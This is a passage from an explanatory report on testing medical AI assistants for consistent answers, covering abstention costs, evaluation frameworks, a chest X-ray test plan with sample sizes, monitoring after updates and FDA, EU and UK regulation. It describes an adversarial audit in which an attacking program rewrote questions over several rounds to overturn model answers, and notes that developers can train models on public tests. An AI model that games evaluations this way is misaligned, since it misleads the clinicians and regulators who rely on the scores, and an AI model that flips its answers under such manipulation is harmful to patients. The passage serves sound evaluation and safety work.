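| GPT-5 | 71 seconds | 29 minutes | 128,000 |

Running the requests at the same time would shorten the wait without lowering the cost, but one slow answer could still delay a case. Five of GPT-5's 1,880 requests took more than 500 seconds, so up to five of the 94 cases would have taken over eight minutes. The software could set a time limit and use the answers that had arrived by then.

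Han and colleagues reported that about ten runs were enough to give stable results, which would halve the computing cost. Software could also stop early if the first few answers agree. Stopping early saves the most runs on easy cases, but even after five matching answers, another run can still produce a less common, contradictory one.

Wienholt and colleagues estimated that the check would cost $0.72 per question with GPT-4o and add a delay of about six seconds if all the calls ran in parallel. The 15 answers cost 11 cents, and the 210 comparisons needed to group them by meaning cost the other 61 cents. A hospital can avoid most of this cost by asking for a fixed category wherever the clinical question allows it, because those answers can be grouped without the comparisons.

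The larger cost may be clinicians' time. In the chest X-ray study, radiologists had to handle 30% of the predictions, but each film had predictions for four findings. If the uncertain ones were spread independently, the share of films with at least one would be

$$1-0.7^4\approx76\%$$

A radiologist would then have to open about three-quarters of the films. Checking a single finding is quicker than reading a whole film, but the saving would be much smaller than 70%. The referred cases are also likely to be harder than average.

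Sadanandan and Behzadan advise hospitals to decide in advance whether referred cases go to the usual reading without AI or to a second reader. It is probably safest to send the case without the model's tentative answer, which could influence the clinician even though the software has flagged it as unreliable.

Wienholt and colleagues would still have a radiologist verify the accepted answers in safety-critical work. Abstention then saves little reading time and mainly shows the radiologist where to be careful. They leave open whether abstention would also make clinicians trust the accepted answers too much. At their stricter threshold, 79 of the 334 accepted GPT-4o answers were wrong, nearly one in four.

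## Combining the tests into a framework for approval and monitoring

Repeating a question or setting a threshold helps with individual answers. A hospital must also decide whether to adopt a model and whether to keep it after an update. An analytics framework is the standing set of tests, measures, limits and monitoring that supports those decisions.

No single test is enough. A model that always answers "no" passes every consistency test, and the fine-tuning that made LLaVA-Rad steadier on Boston films made it much less consistent on Spanish ones. A complete framework therefore contains:

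- a written statement of what the model is for;
- a list of changes to the input that should not alter the answer, and of changes that should;
- results for each case, not just averages;
- limits on each kind of failure, fixed before the test;
- enough cases to show that the model stays within those limits;
- a plan for repeating the tests and for withdrawing the model.

### What researchers have proposed

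Xian and colleagues suggest starting with a written specification of the task and its likely failures. One of their examples, for an assistant that drafts reports on MRI scans, covers conversations of up to 15 turns, scans from the four largest scanner vendors, differences in contrast, cropping and resolution, common artefacts, and paraphrases and typing errors in the prompt. It also includes requests the assistant should refuse, such as a question about an image that isn't an MRI scan.

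Of the proposals covered here, this one comes closest to testing equivalent inputs in both images and text. It also keeps the number of tests manageable, because the tester picks changes that are likely in practice. But Xian and colleagues proposed the method in a short comment article and did not try it on a model. Their example does not specify how many cases to test, how to score them or how many failures are too many. A tester would also have to separate changes that should not affect the answer, such as a paraphrase, from those that should, such as an unreadable scan.

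Their survey of existing models shows that developers are far from this. The most common evidence of robustness, available for a third of the models, was similar performance on several datasets. Only about 10% had results on data from an outside site. Similar averages are weak evidence because the differences between the datasets may be unknown.

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) describes a framework that covers as many tasks as possible. With the help of 29 clinicians, the researchers listed 121 tasks, from suggesting diagnoses to scheduling staff, and assembled 37 benchmarks to represent them. They compared nine language models, the newest from early 2025. A jury of three language models rated the free-text answers. On 56 answers that clinicians also rated, the jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect,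 slightly above the clinicians' agreement with each other (0.43).

MedHELM can help a hospital choose models for closer testing, but it uses only text and does not measure consistency. The paper's "Robustness testing" section describes checks on the grading, in which the researchers changed the members of the jury and looked for faulty reference answers. Neither check gives a model the same case in two forms. The main score is also relative. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini each won 66% of their comparisons with other models, which does not show that either is good enough for a particular ward.

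Developers can train on any fixed test once it is public. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes repeated adversarial audits, in which software generates new test questions each time. The study has since appeared in *Nature Health*, according to MCML (2026), a Munich research centre whose members led the work.

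For the robustness part of the audit, Pan and colleagues took 100 exam questions that a model had answered correctly. An attacking program altered each question for up to five rounds, stopping if the model gave a wrong answer. It used the model's replies to choose among six kinds of change. On average, 94% of the correct answers became wrong. The most resistant model, o4-mini, failed on 69%.

These figures are not flip rates for equivalent inputs, because some of the changes alter the correct answer, for example by asking which treatment is *not* suitable, and others add new options or physiologically impossible details. The attacker also gets several attempts. If each attempt had an independent 43% chance of success, the attacker would succeed on 94% of the answers within five rounds. Some answers would probably have changed even if the original question had simply been repeated, because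 a question entered the test after a single correct answer, which could have been a lucky guess.

The audit's fairness tests are more relevant to inconsistent answers. In these tests, the attacker rewrote a patient's own account in another language or dialect, changed its emotional tone, or changed details such as income and ethnicity. Each kind of change altered about 24% of responses. A single sentence that pushed the model towards a conclusion, for instance by citing an authority, altered 81%.

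| | Written specification | MedHELM | Adversarial audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Whether performance survives the changes likely in one task | Average performance on many medical tasks | How many correct answers an attacker can overturn |
| Images | Yes | No | No, but planned |
| Equivalent inputs | Yes, mixed with inputs that should change the answer | No | Some, mixed with changes to the question itself |
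| Models tested | None | Nine, up to early 2025 | 15, up to mid-2025 |

Even when a test changes only one detail about the patient, a clinician needs to judge whether the model's answer should change. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions that researchers put to 16 language models. In 100 of the questions, the models predicted a patient's risk of death or healthcare costs, and passed only if the prediction stayed the same when researchers changed the patient's sex, race or ethnicity. The average score for race was 0.11, and no model scored above 0.5. But men and women with otherwise identical records can differ in their risk of death, so a prediction that changes with the patient's sex is not always an error.

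### A test plan for a chest X-ray assistant

None of these proposals gives a hospital a complete plan, but the tests from earlier sections can fill the gaps. Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that answers typed questions about whether an adult's chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax. A radiologist also reads every film. The hospital will not use the assistant for children, for CT scans or to decide which films to read first. Each of those uses, and each additional finding, would need its own plan.

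The hospital then chooses changes that its own staff and software make. Cui and colleagues offer a list of 40 image alterations to pick from, 28 of them specific to medicine. For each film, the plan might look like this:

| Change | Runs per film | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | The same answer |
| Reworded question | 5 | The same answer |
| Answer options in reverse order | 1 | The same answer |
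| Image compressed, cropped, brightened or sent through a messaging app | 4 | The same answer, if a radiologist can still see the finding |
| Referral details as fields or as sentences | 2 | The same answer |
| Image removed | 1 | No answer |
| Note that contradicts the film | 1 | A warning about the conflict |

That makes 19 runs per film, 12 of them with an equivalent but altered input. The hospital should fix the number of runs in advance, since the flip rate depends on it.

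For each film, the tester records the most common answer in the five plain runs, how often it occurred, and whether it was correct. The tester also records which altered versions changed the answer and in which direction. If a film with a pneumothorax gets "yes" in every version except the one from the messaging app, the hospital has found a possible missed diagnosis and a likely cause.

The limits should depend on what each failure would do to a patient. These percentages are illustrations, not established standards:

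| Failure | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A film with a pneumothorax gets "yes" in some equivalent versions and "no" in others | 1% | An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal |
| A film without one also gets both answers | 5% | A false alarm costs time and perhaps another scan |
| A film gets the same wrong answer in every version | The radiologists' own error rate on these films | Consistency tests cannot detect this |
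| The assistant reports a finding with no image | 1% | The answer cannot come from the film |

The hospital can check a limit by estimating how many patients it would affect. Suppose the hospital takes 25,000 chest X-rays a year and 2% show a pneumothorax, or 500 patients. At a flip rate of 1%, the answer for about five of them would depend on how someone asked the question or saved the file. If the radiologist's own reading caught four of those five, one patient a year would remain at risk. If the hospital considers that too many, it needs a lower limit.

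### How many films the plan needs

The calculation for checking an abstention threshold also works here. If the true flip rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no flips in 300 independent films is

$$0.99^{300}\approx 4.9\%$$

A perfect result on 300 films is therefore still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below a given limit, a hospital needs this many films:

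| Limit | No flips | At most one flip | At most two flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 1,258 |

A good model can fail on the smallest sample by bad luck, so a larger one is sometimes better. An assistant with a true flip rate of 0.2% would get through 299 films without a flip only 55% of the time. If the hospital used 628 films and allowed two flips, the same assistant would pass 87% of the time. The plan could therefore use 628 films with a pneumothorax and, for the looser limit of 5%, 124 films without one.

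These must come from 752 different patients. Thirty films in ten versions each give 300 comparisons, but if all versions of a film tend to succeed or fail together, the test contains little more than 30 independent cases. With no flips among 30 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%. Results for subgroups are also weaker because they rest on fewer cases. If only 60 of the films came from portable scanners, finding no flips among them would rule out a flip rate of 5% but not one of 4%.

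Finding enough positive X-rays is the hard part. The hospital in this example would need about 15 months of X-rays to collect 628 patients with a pneumothorax. It could search its archive or pool cases with other hospitals. Public collections are easier to get, but the model may have been trained on them.

A small trial can save most of this work if the model is poor. MedGemma-4B contradicted itself on 15.6% of the Boston questions in PSF-Med. A model with that flip rate would have about a 3% chance of getting through 20 films without a contradiction. It makes sense to collect the full set only for models that pass the small trial.

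### Repeating the tests after an update

An approval covers only the version that the hospital tested. The hospital should rerun the same films whenever somebody changes the model, the prompt, the settings or the software that converts the images. Seemingly minor technical choices can matter. Cui and colleagues tested models that outline structures in medical images and found that those trained with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, lost nearly twice as much performance on altered images as those trained with full fine-tuning. Changing one thing at a time also helps, because a hospital that updates the model and the image software on the same day can't tell which update caused a new error.

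The comparison should again be case by case. Suppose the old version was right on 700 of the 752 films and the new one on 686, with 18 answers going from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen only from 93.1% to 91.2%, but the update has probably made the model worse. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur in only 0.4% of such tests. The negative flip rate is 18 out of 700, or 2.6%. A second run of the old version shows how many answers would have changed without any update, so the hospital should run it before the vendor withdraws that version.

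A vendor may also update a model without notice. The hospital can catch this by sending the model a small part of the fixed set every day. If an update changes 5% of answers, a sample of 20 films has a 64% chance of including at least one changed answer, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. The check works best if the model normally repeats its answers exactly. Otherwise, the hospital has to compare the number of changes with the usual daily variation.

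The films in the fixed set stay the same, so testing on them cannot reveal changes in the patients or the scanners. To detect those changes, the hospital has to monitor the assistant's answers in daily use. In the example, the assistant sees 500 films a week and should report a pneumothorax in about ten. A week with no pneumothorax reports would happen by chance about once in 24,000 weeks, so it should trigger an alarm at once. A smaller fault takes longer to find. If the assistant began to miss half of all cases, it would still report at least one in more than 99% of weeks. Over four weeks, however, the hospital would expect about 40 reports, and it could set the alarm at 21 or fewer. An assistant that missed half of all cases would then have a nearly two-thirds chance of triggering the alarm within four weeks.

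Such an alarm may reflect a change in the mix of patients rather than a fault in the model, so someone has to compare a sample of recent answers with radiologists' readings. To make this possible, the logs should store the versions of the model, prompt and image software with every answer.

The hospital also needs to be able to return to the earlier version. If it runs the model on its own machines, it can keep the old weights and settings. If it rents the model, it depends on the vendor to keep the old version available, so the contract should include a notice period and a period when both versions are available. During that overlap, the new version can answer real cases without showing its answers to clinicians. If the old version is no longer available, the safe alternative is to read the films without the assistant.

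None of the three research proposals reports results from a hospital that reran equivalent inputs after each update. Regulated products have no track record either, because as of September 2026, according to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not yet decided what it will expect from such devices. Its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency states that the paper sets no expectations for evidence. The comment period ended on 19 October. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

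The discussion paper is still the best indication of what may come. According to Lenz (2026) in *Regulating a Moving Target*, it would grade risk on two scales, one running from software that only informs to software that acts on its own, and the other measuring the consequences of a wrong answer. Testing before approval would start with benchmarks, followed by confirmation on real patient data, in a trial where clinicians don't see the answers, or in a prospective study. After approval, the FDA suggests repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of answers, and watching for a decline in performance.

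This resembles the plan for the chest X-ray assistant, but it has no clear place for consistency. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) lists the five proposed areas of competence as clinical knowledge, analytic capabilities, safety behaviours, communication and generalizability. A test of equivalent inputs might fit under generalizability. The FDA recognises that the same prompt can produce different results and that nobody can test every possible input. It suggests comparing a device with a panel of clinicians or a median clinician. On its own, that comparison would miss a model whose average performance matches the clinicians' but whose individual answers change with the wording of the prompt.

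Lenz also points out that the paper does not explain how a manufacturer should derive its acceptance criteria. This is a serious gap because a manufacturer without a limit on failures can run every test and still not know whether the device has passed.

Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency's earlier guidance allowed for this approach, but that the agency has been reluctant to use it. For inconsistent models, this approach would be risky unless the monitoring could quickly detect changes in individual answers.

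Many devices will run on a model from another company. The law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), explains that the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, whoever supplied the model. The FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates to that model, and mentions contracts and technical controls. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

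Updates can already be handled through a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device when it first applies for approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, later changes that follow the plan do not need a supplementary application if the device remains safe and effective. The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI devices, final since August 2025, is not binding. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance sets out when a change still requires a new submission. A fixed set of films with limits would fit naturally into such a plan. It is harder to see how a manufacturer could describe in advance an update that another company has not yet designed.

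The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life was still not final in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency wants to finish it in fiscal year 2027 and draft guidance on generative AI in the same period. A senator has also released a draft bill that would give the FDA new powers over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

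In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021 and requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to start on 2 August 2027 for such devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 at the latest. Xian and colleagues consider the Act too general to guide tests in a specific medical field. A developer who wants to show consistent performance still has to choose the inputs, measures and limits.

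On 16 June 2025, Great Britain tightened its rules on monitoring medical devices after they are sold. The rules cover devices in general and are not specific to generative AI. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), is working on rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

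Reporting standards could help in the meantime. Under *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), a guideline for health economics studies, researchers should state whether they tested robustness to typing errors, ambiguous phrasing and small changes to the prompt, and describe any variation they found. If they ran no such test, they should explain why. The guideline treats these tests as less relevant when software always sends the same tightly controlled prompt. That exception would be unwise for medical images, because the image file and the model version can change while the prompt stays the same.

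### Objections

Cost is the most obvious objection to such a framework, and clinicians' time costs more than the computing. The chest X-ray plan needs 14,288 answers, which would cost about $105 at the price per answer that Wienholt and colleagues paid for GPT-4o, although reasoning models can cost more. MedHELM's 37 benchmarks cost between $805 and $1,850 per model. A radiologist who spends 20 seconds on each of the 3,008 altered images would need about 17 hours to check them, and confirming the correct answer for every film would take additional time. Most of this work is only necessary once, because later versions of the model can be tested on the same films.

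Industry groups worry more about delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would have to meet the requirements, but the concern is reasonable. Rejecting an assistant for harmless changes in phrasing does not make a hospital safer. Limits based on harm reduce this risk because they are strict only where a changed answer could hurt someone.

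A test can also become a training target. If a developer learns which films a model failed on and trains it on them, the next score will rise even if the model is no better on other films. MedHELM's researchers keep 14 of their datasets private for this reason, among others. A hospital that sends its films to a vendor's server has to rely on the contract to keep them out of training. Pan and colleagues avoid fixed questions, but they acknowledge that developers could still train against their kinds of attack. New questions also make scores harder to compare over time, because a lower score may mean the attacker has improved. A hospital can therefore use a fixed set to compare versions and a fresh, unseen set for each new approval.

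The most serious objection is that nobody knows how much such a framework would help patients. Xian and colleagues, the MedHELM researchers and Pan and colleagues did not measure patient outcomes. Radiologists may already catch most inconsistent answers, in which case stricter tests would change little. They may also trust an approved assistant too much. A trial could compare hospitals with and without the framework, but it would need about 4,700 patients with a pneumothorax in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed pneumothoraces from 1% to 0.5%. If each hospital sees 500 such patients a year, each group would need more than nine hospitals for a full year, and more still if results vary between hospitals.
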